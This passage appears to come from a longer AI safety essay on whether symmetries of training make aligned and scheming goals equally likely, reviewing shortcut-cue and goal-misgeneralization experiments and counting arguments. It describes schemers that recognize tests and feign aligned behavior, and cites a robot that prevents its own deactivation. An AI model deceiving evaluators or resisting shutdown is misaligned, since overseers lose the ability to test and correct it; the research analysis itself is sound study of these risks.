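If every cat in a set of training photographs is white and every dog is black, a network can sort them by color or by shape. Both rules fit the training data, but they classify a black cat differently. Researchers have run many experiments of this kind, and in most of them nearly every random seed produced a network that learned the same rule. The clearest exception is an experiment in which the two cues were copies of each other.

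### What an exact symmetry predicts

If a symmetry of training swaps rule A with rule B, training from a random seed is as likely to produce a network that follows A as one that follows B. This also holds for networks that follow a rule inconsistently, so a network that follows A on 70 percent of new inputs is as likely as one that follows B on 70 percent of them.

A larger network or a longer run may change how many seeds learn either rule, but if the symmetry remains exact, A and B should stay equally common.

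An even split at a single scale is weak evidence of a symmetry. A fair coin flipped 80 times gives 31 to 49 heads about 97 percent of the time, so 80 seeds are too few to distinguish a 50 percent chance from a 55 percent chance, which would take about 800.

The split can also be even by coincidence. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers, with 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes the seeds formed two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful seeds gradually rose to a majority. At some size in between, success and failure must have been about equally common, even though no symmetry swaps right answers with wrong ones.

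### Two rules for forming a question

Zhao, Qin and colleagues also studied a task with two competing rules. A transformer has to turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
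|---|---|---|
| The cat does chase the dogs that do bark. | Does the cat chase the dogs that do bark? | Does the cat chase the dogs that do bark? |
| The cat that doesn't swim does jump. | Doesn't the cat that swim does jump? | Does the cat that doesn't swim jump? |

All the training questions were like the first row, where the rules agree. The test used sentences like the second row, so a network scores 100 percent if it follows the hierarchical rule and zero if it follows the linear rule.

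The training data also included statements that the network only had to repeat. Some had a clause in the middle, as in the second row, which encourages the hierarchical rule, while others had it at the end, which encourages the linear rule. Zhao, Qin and colleagues varied this mix and trained the network with 80 random seeds for each mix.

When fewer than 10 percent of the repeated statements had a clause in the middle, average test accuracy was close to zero. At 10 percent, some seeds scored about zero and others between 80 and 100 percent. Higher proportions made the hierarchical rule more likely, but even at 100 percent some seeds learned the linear rule.

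Changing the mix could itself break a symmetry, so varying depth is a better test. With the mix fixed at 90 percent, three-layer networks clustered around 70 percent accuracy, and few reached 100 percent. Most six-layer networks scored 100 percent, and some scored zero. If a symmetry exchanged the two rules, every three-layer network that scored 70 percent would have an equally likely counterpart that scored 30 percent or less, and as many six-layer networks would have scored zero as scored 100 percent. Neither happened, so training had no such symmetry at either depth.

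### Equally informative cues

Earlier experiments had found much more lopsided results. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, trained networks to sort small black-and-white images into three classes. Each image contained a scatter of dots and three symbols, and either the arrangement of the dots or the combination of symbols was enough to identify the class. After training on both cues, a typical network classified 96 percent of images correctly from the dots alone and 33 percent from the symbols alone, which is no better than guessing.

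The networks probably relied on the dots because dots are faster to learn. Networks trained only on dots needed about 95 passes through the data, while those trained only on symbols needed about 849. Once a network had lowered its loss by using the dots, little error remained that learning the symbols could correct. When Wolnitza and Dellen made the dots misleading in 23 percent of the images, the networks learned to use both cues.

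In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared more cues and more kinds of network. Their training images showed simple objects whose color, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so each cue predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on mismatched combinations. Fully connected networks and image transformers relied almost exclusively on color, while a convolutional network relied on color most but also used the other cues. Results varied little across ten initializations. When they left color out, the networks relied on size instead.

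If training treated color and shape symmetrically, about half the seeds would have produced networks that classify by shape. The cues were equal only in how well they predicted the label. A single pixel can reveal an object's color, but recognizing its shape requires comparing many pixels, and no simple exchange of weights turns one calculation into the other. Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference to simplicity and found that solutions based on the preferred cues occupy much more of weight space.

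### Coins, mazes and colors

Similar experiments exist for reinforcement learning, where the rules are naturally described as goals. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a video game called CoinRun. The only reward was for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behavior. When the coin was somewhere else, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, consistently across seeds.

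Later tests found similar results. *CoinRun* (2023) found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The small advantage may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested mazes with cheese and a game with keys and chests. There too, some agents did well when the intended goal and a substitute goal required the same behavior, but competently pursued the substitute when the two differed.

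A small change in the training data can affect which rule an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin far more often if just 2 percent of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last 20 percent of the level was enough for agents to later find coins anywhere, although many other rules would also have fitted the training levels.

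A rule can persist even when it no longer fits the data perfectly. In one of the mazes that Langosco and colleagues built, the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and agents learned to go to the corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in a small region around the corner, the agents still used the corner as a guide, even though it sometimes led them to the wrong square.

Which cue an agent follows also depends on the setup. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the yellow gem 89 percent of the time, so color mattered more than shape. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained over 100 agents to reach objects such as red crosses and black rings, and shape usually influenced which new objects the agents went to more than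 color did. If there were an exact symmetry between color and shape, we would expect an even split across seeds in both studies.

Brown and Young trained many of their agents on one object and then on another. What the agents learned about the first object often persisted, and reversing the order could change their final preferences. So even if two cues are interchangeable at the start of training, one stage can give one of them an advantage in the next.

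### Cues that are interchangeable by construction

Testing the prediction of an even split requires cues that are interchangeable to the network, not just equally informative. In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning in Multi-modal Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) made such cues by giving each network two copies of the same input. Each copy went into its own branch, and the two branches had the same design and were connected so that information passed between them.

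Exchanging the two branches, along with their connections, leaves the training loss unchanged because both branches receive the same input. Exchanging them before a step of stochastic gradient descent gives the same result as exchanging them after it, and their initial weights are drawn from the same distribution. But the exchange can change what the network does if the two inputs later differ, for example if only one of them is blurred.

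Wu and colleagues measured how much accuracy each branch lost when they cut off information from the other input. In one network that recognized hand gestures, the color branch lost 63 percent of its accuracy without information from the depth images, while the depth branch lost only 1 percent without information from the color images. The difference between these two losses, here 0.62, measures how lopsided the network is. The table gives the size of the average difference for each task, taken over 27 to 80 networks.

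| Task | Two different inputs | Same input twice |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, from a colored and a gray image | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Objects, from front and rear views | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Hand gestures, from depth and color video | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Many individual networks relied mainly on one input. But when the inputs were identical, the differences in reliance were distributed symmetrically around zero, so neither copy had an advantage across seeds. An average of zero alone would not have shown this symmetry. The networks also trained at many different learning rates, which should not matter if a symmetry holds.

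In another experiment, Wu and colleagues used two different views and added an ℓ1 penalty on the weights. Strong penalties made the networks more lopsided. With identical inputs, a penalty could also make individual networks more lopsided, but it could not favor either copy.

Brown and Young's mazes contain another exact symmetry. Red and blue objects each use one of the image's three color channels, so training on blue goals mirrors training on red ones. Brown and Young used this as a reason to skip some of the blue runs. The symmetry also gives a testable prediction. Suppose an agent trains only on black goals, in mazes that contain nothing red or blue, and its initial weights treat the channels alike. Across seeds, it should be as likely to favor a red cross as a blue one when offered both. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so their results offer little evidence on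 this.

### Why nearly symmetric is not nearly even

The front and rear views in Wu and colleagues' experiment were almost equally informative. Networks that saw only the front were 89 percent accurate, and those that saw only the rear were 88 percent accurate. Yet networks that saw both still leaned toward one view on average. A small model shows how a slight difference can grow. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = p²x₁ + q²x₂,

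and train it on the single input (1, c) with a target of 1, starting from small positive weights. If c = 1, exchanging p and q is an exact symmetry. If c = 1.01, the second input is 1 percent stronger and the symmetry is only approximate.

Under the loss ½(f − 1)², one step of gradient descent gives

p_new = p(1 + 2η(1 − f)), q_new = q(1 + 2ηc(1 − f)).

Early in training f is close to zero. With η = 0.05 and c = 1.1, each step therefore multiplies p by about 1.1 and q by about 1.11. The difference compounds like interest, and after 40 steps p has grown about 45-fold and q about 65-fold. For very small steps, the exact relation is

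q/q₀ = (p/p₀)ᶜ,

where p₀ and q₀ are the initial weights.

The middle column of the table shows how much of the trained model's output comes from x₂ when both weights start at 0.001. For the last column, each seed draws both starting weights independently and uniformly between 0.0009 and 0.0011.

| Advantage of x₂ | Output from x₂, equal starts | Seeds that rely mostly on x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
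| 1% | 54% | 79% |
| 3% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 79% | 100% |

When one rule has a 1 percent advantage, training ends with that rule on about 79 percent of seeds instead of half. With a 3 percent advantage, it does so on every seed. Smaller initial weights increase the effect of an advantage because they have to grow for longer. If all the starting values were a thousand times smaller, training would end with the rule that has a 1 percent advantage on 95 percent of seeds.

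More variation between seeds has the opposite effect. If the initial weights ranged over a factor of ten, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a rule with the same 1 percent advantage would win in only about 53 percent of seeds. So the odds depend not just on the size of an asymmetry in the data, but on how much training amplifies it relative to the random differences between seeds.

Amplification can be much stronger in real networks. *Modality Competition* (2022) finds that in networks with two inputs, a slight initial difference can make the neurons for one input grow large while those for the other stay close to their random starting values. The leading input then dominates until the end of training. With identical inputs, only the seed can create the initial difference. That would explain why individual networks in Wu and colleagues' experiment were lopsided even though neither copy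 won more often.

A network can learn one input first even when the other reduces the loss more, as in an example from *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025).

### Language models that differ only by seed

Language models trained on the same data with different seeds also end up different, though nobody designed their data to make two rules fit equally well. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using five seeds at each size. At first the models became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They diverged sharply when they started to use context, though their loss kept falling. The larger models then slowly became more alike again, while the smallest mostly did not.

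The late convergence limits what a symmetry could change, because models trained from different seeds can all agree only on behavior that the symmetry leaves unchanged. But Fehlauer and colleagues measured average differences over ordinary text, and the models' predictions of rare words were less alike at the end of training than at the start. Models could therefore agree on most text and still split evenly on unusual inputs.

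Safety behavior varies between seeds too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned the same models on the same data with five seeds. Harmfulness scores varied most for a small Llama model, from 0.73 to 0.82. Some of that range may come from randomness in how the models generated their answers.

Pretraining seeds matter more for which requests a model refuses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 billion-parameter models the same safety training. The refusal patterns of two models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.984 on average. For models from separate runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811, only slightly higher than the 0.779 for models pretrained on different data. This supports the earlier point that fine-tuning one checkpoint many times reveals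 little about what other pretraining runs would produce.

Even repeating a pretraining run with the same seed gave a correlation of only about 0.84. The repeated runs had the same initial weights and data order, but graphics processors do not always round calculations the same way, and such tiny differences can grow during training.

None of these studies tested whether opposite behaviors are equally common. A correlation of 0.811 measures how much two runs differ, but not whether each pattern of refusals has an equally likely counterpart. Chang and colleagues had three pretraining seeds for each dataset, far too few to estimate how likely each pattern is.

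### From rules to goals

It can be hard to tell what goal an agent has learned, even in a simple game. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level might be heading for the wall there rather than simply going right. Further tests suggested that it had learned to go right. But the agent also had a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses actions. The critic had learned to value a location, so the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

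Brown and Young offer some evidence that describing such agents in terms of goals is useful. They scored the objects for each agent based on which ones it tended to reach first. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of held-out pairs. This shows that the agents' choices were fairly consistent, but not why they made them. An agent that valued an object for itself and one that used it as a means to something else could have the same scores.

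That distinction separates an aligned model from a schemer. The coin agent went right in training because going right had led to reward, not because it had worked out that good behavior would protect some other goal. None of these experiments compared an aligned goal with a scheming one, so their lopsided results do not show which of the two training would favor. The even split in Wu and colleagues' experiment came from two copies of the same input, which is much easier to arrange than a swap between goals that meets all four conditions from the previous section.

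The method may not work on schemers. Researchers could identify the coin agent's rule by moving the coin because the agent did not react to being tested. A schemer that recognized the test could go for the coin anyway, and a researcher who sorted seeds by test results would then count it as aligned.

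## What would a symmetry show about how likely scheming is?

Suppose researchers found a group of symmetries that training preserves and that turn some goals into others. Training would then be equally likely to produce any of the goals in a single orbit, which is a set of goals that the symmetries turn into one another. But the probability of scheming also depends on each orbit's total probability, which the symmetries do not determine.

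### Shares of an orbit

Let P(a) be the share of seeds that produce a model with goal a. If a symmetry g turns every model with goal a into a model with goal ga, and g⁻¹ does the reverse, then P(ga) = P(a). So if an orbit contains n goals with total probability q, each goal has probability q/n.

Now suppose training always produces one of 1,000 goals, of which one is aligned and 999 are scheming. If all of them belong to one orbit, they are equally likely, as the strict counting argument assumes, and the aligned goal has a probability of 0.1 percent.

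If the aligned goal is instead alone in its orbit, symmetry allows its probability, p, to be anything from 0 to 1. Even if all 999 scheming goals are interchangeable, symmetry requires only that each has a probability of (1 − p)/999, which is about 0.01 percent when p = 0.9 and about 0.1 percent when p = 0. Splitting the scheming goals into 999,000 instead of 999 would divide the same 1 − p into smaller shares.

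| How the symmetry groups the 1,000 goals | Probability of the aligned goal |
|---|---|
| All in one orbit | 0.1% |
| Aligned goal with 9 schemers, the other 990 together | 0 to 10% |
| Aligned goal with 1 schemer, the other 998 together | 0 to 50% |
| Aligned goal alone, all 999 schemers together | 0 to 100% |

In general, if orbit j has total probability qⱼ and contains aⱼ aligned goals out of nⱼ, then

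P(aligned) = Σ qⱼ aⱼ/nⱼ.

This is a weighted average of the aligned share in each orbit. Symmetry guarantees that it matches the overall count only if every orbit has the same aligned share.

In an earlier section, the easiest swap to arrange seemed to be one between two schemers' goals. Finding many such swaps would not make scheming any more likely, because they leave the aligned goal in its own orbit. But a single swap between the aligned goal and a scheming one would mean that scheming is at least as likely as alignment.

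### Bertrand's chord

The strict counting argument needs some way to compare orbits. One candidate is the principle of indifference, which would treat all goals as equally likely. The principle's answers depend on what we choose to treat as equally likely, as the mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889 with a problem about circles.

If an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, how likely is a chord drawn at random in the circle to be longer than a side of the triangle? The chord is longer if its midpoint lies less than half a radius from the center.

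| What we treat as uniformly distributed | Probability of a long chord |
|---|---|
| The chord's distance from the center | 1/2 |
| The chord's two endpoints on the circle | 1/3 |
| The chord's midpoint inside the circle | 1/4 |

*The Well-Posed Problem* (Jaynes, 1973) argued that the question does have a definite answer. Jaynes imagined someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. The problem does not specify the observer's viewpoint or the circle's size or exact position, so a definite answer cannot depend on any of them.

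The first symmetry is rotation. If the observer's direction doesn't matter, the density of midpoints can depend only on their distance r from the center. Midpoints at the same distance form an orbit and are equally likely, but rotation doesn't determine how likely one distance is compared with another.

Next, the straws that hit a smaller circle with the same center should form the same pattern, scaled down. This rules out uniform endpoints. The density must have the form

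f(r) = c r^(c−2) / (2πR^c),

where R is the circle's radius and c can be any positive number. The probability of a long chord is then (1/2)^c, which can still take any value between 0 and 1.

Finally, the pattern should stay the same if the circle is moved slightly to one side. Jaynes showed that this forces c to equal 1, so the answer is 1/2. Rotations and translations together can move any line onto any other, so there are no separate orbits to compare.

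Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by tossing broom straws onto a circle five inches across. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched the prediction.

But Jaynes did not think ignorance alone could produce this match, because two events do not become equally frequent just because we can't tell which is more likely. A precise machine could toss straws to produce any distribution of chords on a particular circle. Jaynes expected the predicted distribution only if the person tossing the straws lacked the skill to produce different patterns on neighboring circles.

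Gradient descent is more like the machine, because in most of the experiments with two rules that both fit the training data, nearly every seed led to the same rule. Jaynes's argument also requires that the problem look the same after the transformation, but swapping "help people" with "make paperclips" changes what the training data reward.

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, disputes even the solution for the chord, arguing that Jaynes's method can produce every answer that the principle of indifference produces. Drory describes another simple experiment that supports a different symmetry-based answer, and concludes that we still have to specify how someone selects the chord. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, identifies an alternative to making the problem well posed, as Jaynes tries to do, which is to distinguish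 several problems that the original wording conflates.

*counting arguments in ai safety* applies Bertrand's paradox to the goals of future AI systems. One reader objected that friendly goals take up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any reasonable description. The author replied that this just counts descriptions instead of goals. In the author's analogy, perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still thinks counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how training works.

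### Ignorance and mechanism

Philosophers have also asked why inferences from symmetry to probability work as well as they do. In *Inferring Probabilities from Symmetries* (1998), Michael Strevens argues that experience justifies such inferences, provided they rely on symmetries in the mechanism that produces the outcomes. Strevens rejects the principle of indifference as an explanation of their success. North goes further and argues that a priori symmetries need not constrain even the probabilities we assign before we have any evidence.

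In *Probability and Symmetry* (2001), Paul Bartha and Richard Johns defend a more limited use of symmetry, in which outcomes count as equally probable relative to a class of symmetries. For training, the natural class is the set of transformations that training preserves. Outcomes within an orbit are then equally probable, but this doesn't determine the probability ratios between orbits.

Equal odds from ignorance and equal odds from a mechanism lead to different predictions once we have seen some results. Suppose we know that a training setup produces rule A on 90 percent of seeds or rule B on 90 percent of seeds, but have no idea which. For the first seed, we should give A a probability of one half. If that seed produces A, the probability that the next one does too rises to

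0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If a known symmetry of training exchanges A and B, each has a probability of one half on the next seed, whatever the first seed produced. Even if ignorance justified giving an aligned goal and a scheming one equal odds, it would not justify expecting half of all seeds to produce each.

### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope object in the AI Optimists essay that the same reasoning gives the wrong answer about ordinary learning. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new data than generalize to it. If counting worked, we should expect almost every trained network to *overfit*, or do well on its training data and badly on new data.

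Their example is the addition of numbers with up to four digits, which has 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. In the experiment they cite, researchers trained networks on just 992 problems, and the networks generalized. If every function that fits those problems were equally likely, the probability of getting more than half of the other problems right would be roughly one in 10^185,000,000.

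Networks that overfit do exist. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit the training data but fail on held-out data. In one two-class task, these networks were less than 53 percent accurate on the held-out data, close to guessing, while an ordinarily trained network reached 98.5 percent. Many of the overfit networks had weights close to those that ordinary training found.

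The addition experiment also rules out a symmetry among all possible answers to the unseen problems. With that symmetry, every function that fits the training data would be equally likely, and networks could not generalize. Training could still have a symmetry between two goals, even if right and wrong sums are not interchangeable.

Belrose and Pope write that deep learning is strongly biased toward generalizing the way people want. One reader objected that developers have learned to predict how networks will generalize, and that they collect more varied data when a network learns the wrong rule. On this view, networks generalize well partly because developers correct them, and it would be harder to correct a schemer that behaves well in tests.

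### What the hazy version claims

Carlsmith replied in the comments on the AI Optimists essay that the hazy counting argument starts from uncertainty about which goals training favors and does not assume a uniform distribution.

The reply extends the example of Bob's dinner. Suppose the city also has a thousand movie theaters, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that Bob went golfing last week. Counting would have led us to expect a movie, but Carlsmith doubts that this wrong prediction should change our guess about the restaurant much. Similarly, it may have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had tested it, and we may not learn much about scheming from finding that overfitting is rare.

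It would reveal more if some known bias of gradient descent explained both. Carlsmith asks what that bias would be. It can't simply be a bias toward consistency between training and testing, because a schemer pursues the same goal in each. It could be a bias toward simplicity, but some people argue schemers have simpler goals.

Belrose and Pope answer that the hazy version still relies on indifference, applied to an even less well-defined set of "ways" to become a schemer. Carlsmith objects that they offer no alternative for cases where we know very little. If one of a thousand people in a town is a murderer, he argues, it seems reasonable to start by giving each person a small probability of being the murderer. Belrose replies that a detective should use whatever evidence is available, and that people are a natural unit to count in a murder case, whereas goals have no such unit.

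We can make the hazy version more precise by writing it as a mixture. Suppose we think there is a 20 percent chance that training roughly follows the count, so that it almost always produces a schemer, and an 80 percent chance that it almost never produces one. The probability of scheming is then about 20 percent. This calculation needs no symmetry, but its result depends entirely on the 20 percent we assumed, which the number of scheming goals does not determine.

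Evidence about training can raise or lower that figure. Carlsmith warns that counting may leave out "the full power of the selection pressure" that training applies to goals. For example, a schemer must work out how good behavior serves its goal and look for chances to defect, and this extra effort may hurt its performance. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behavior drastically in response to subtle cues. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, far below Carlsmith's 25 percent.

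### Counting programs

In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger agreed that counting functions is a mistake, but objected that a sound argument would count the programs or weight settings that implement each function.

For example, a computer might read 20 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and run them as a program. If a rule needs only 5 bits, the other 15 can be anything, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 bit strings implement it. A rule that needs 15 bits has only 2⁵ = 32. Together, 500 of these 15-bit rules have 16,000 bit strings, so the simpler rule is about twice as likely as all 500 combined.

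Counting programs therefore does not imply that networks should overfit. A network can memorize the data in many ways, but each takes a long program, while the simple rule has a huge number of equivalent programs. Hubinger also argues that larger networks generalize better because they come closer to favoring the simplest pattern that fits the data.

The same method can favor either schemers or aligned models. Suppose a model is a string of 20 bits. Both kinds of model need 8 bits for general abilities, and an aligned model needs 6 more to specify its goal, which leaves 6 free bits, or 64 possible strings. A schemer can have almost any goal, so it needs no bits for its goal, but it needs some for the extra reasoning. The method favors schemers if that reasoning takes fewer than 6 bits, and aligned models if it takes more.

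| Bits for the schemer's extra reasoning | Bit strings for schemers | Bit strings for aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 64 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 16 | 64 |

Schemers are more likely only if their extra reasoning takes fewer bits than specifying the intended goal. Nobody knows either number for a real model. Carlsmith suspects that a schemer's simpler goal saves little, because both kinds of model need detailed concepts such as honesty and human values, and the intended goal may need little more than a pointer to one of them. He guesses that the disadvantages of the extra reasoning substantially outweigh the benefit of a simpler goal.

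In this model, the equal odds do come from a symmetry. Flipping any of the 20 bits turns a string into another that is equally likely, so all the strings form a single orbit. But this is a symmetry of a computer that reads random bits. Carlsmith notes that discussions of simplicity are often vague about how gradient descent selects for it, and Belrose sees no reason to expect conclusions about such computers to apply to neural networks. Hubinger replied that the formal model was meant only to show what was wrong with the overfitting parallel.

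Another reader asked what counting possibilities still adds once some get more weight than others. We can count lottery tickets to work out the odds because each ticket is equally likely to win. But if some tickets were a thousand times as likely to win as others, we could learn little from the count without the weights.

### Which versions need a symmetry?

Hubinger would also accept an argument that counts weight settings, but thinks nobody understands them well enough yet. We don't need the principle of indifference for this version, because developers choose the distribution of the initial weights. The probability of scheming is the probability of drawing a seed that leads to a schemer, but it is hard to find out which seeds do.

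This also fits the view of the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply the principle of indifference only to variables that explain the others. Belrose and Pope discuss this restriction but do not accept it. In training, the seed helps to explain both the goal and the behavior, and we already know the seed's distribution.

| Version of the argument | Does it need a symmetry of training? | What else it needs |
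|---|---|---|
| Strict count of goals | Yes, or another reason why the goals are equally likely | A well-defined list of goals |
| Hazy count | No | A defensible degree of belief about what training favors |
| Count of programs | No | Evidence that training favors short programs |
| Count of weight settings | No | Knowledge of which seeds lead to schemers |
| Arguments about the path of training | No | Evidence about which goals appear first or are easiest to reach |

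The last row refers to two further arguments in Carlsmith's report. The first is that a model might acquire a long-term goal before it understands that it is in training, and start scheming once it understands this. The second is that turning a model into a schemer might be the easiest way for gradient descent to improve its performance. Both arguments rely partly on the large number of scheming goals, but neither requires those goals to be equally likely.

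An exact symmetry would still be useful evidence for the versions of the argument that don't need one. For example, if half the seeds that lead to schemers had aligned counterparts, we would know, without identifying any of them, that training produces aligned models at least half as often as schemers.

### Permuting an agent's targets

Turner and Tadepalli's power-seeking theorem also uses orbits, but its permutations change the target of an agent's decision procedure. In the earlier Pac-Man example, the permutations rearranged the values of the three possible outcomes.

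Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as death and survival. A decision procedure is *n-retargetable* from A to B if every list of values that makes it favor A can be rearranged into n different lists that make it favor B, and no two starting lists share a rearranged list. Every orbit then contains at least n times as many lists that favor B as lists that favor A.

This avoids having to compare orbits. If B has at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit, ignoring ties, then it has at least that share of the total probability, however the orbits are weighted. The conclusion therefore holds for every probability distribution that treats rearranged lists as equally likely. In the count of goals, by contrast, an aligned goal alone in its orbit could have any probability.

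Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five possible first moves, including going down a ladder. If an agent chooses the move with the highest reward, a list that favors going down can be rearranged to favor any of the other four moves. So at least four fifths of the lists in each orbit favor one of those four, again ignoring ties.

The result depends on the agent's abilities. Suppose there is a key in the first room and a sword a few rooms away. If a training algorithm can discover both, swapping their rewards can turn an agent that stays for the key into one that leaves for the sword. But an older algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so no rearrangement of the rewards makes its agent leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so tend to produce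 agents that seek power.

The theorem is about different choices of reward, not different seeds. Developers also do not choose rewards by shuffling them, and may deliberately pick one of the few lists in an orbit that do not favor power-seeking.

Applying the theorem to a trained agent's own goals requires another assumption. Turner and Tadepalli point out that a trained agent need not want the reward used to train it, because reward mainly determines how training changes the network. They speculate that different rewards would still produce different internal goals. Even if that is right, an agent can seek power without scheming. One of their examples is a mapmaking robot that prevents its own deactivation, which its developers might want it to do.

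Turner has since become a critic of counting arguments and now considers the power-seeking theorems irrelevant. Turner objects that the argument for scheming counts functions without considering how many weight settings implement each. A better argument would have to compare the volumes of weight space that implement each function, taking the network's internal symmetries into account. As an earlier section showed, the h! orderings of a layer's h neurons cancel in such a comparison, but differences in how many neurons each function needs may not.

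Turner's criticism is about models trained to predict text and then lightly fine-tuned with human feedback, not systems deliberately trained to act as autonomous agents. Carlsmith's 25 percent estimate is for goal-directed models trained on long, varied, real-world tasks, so both could be right.
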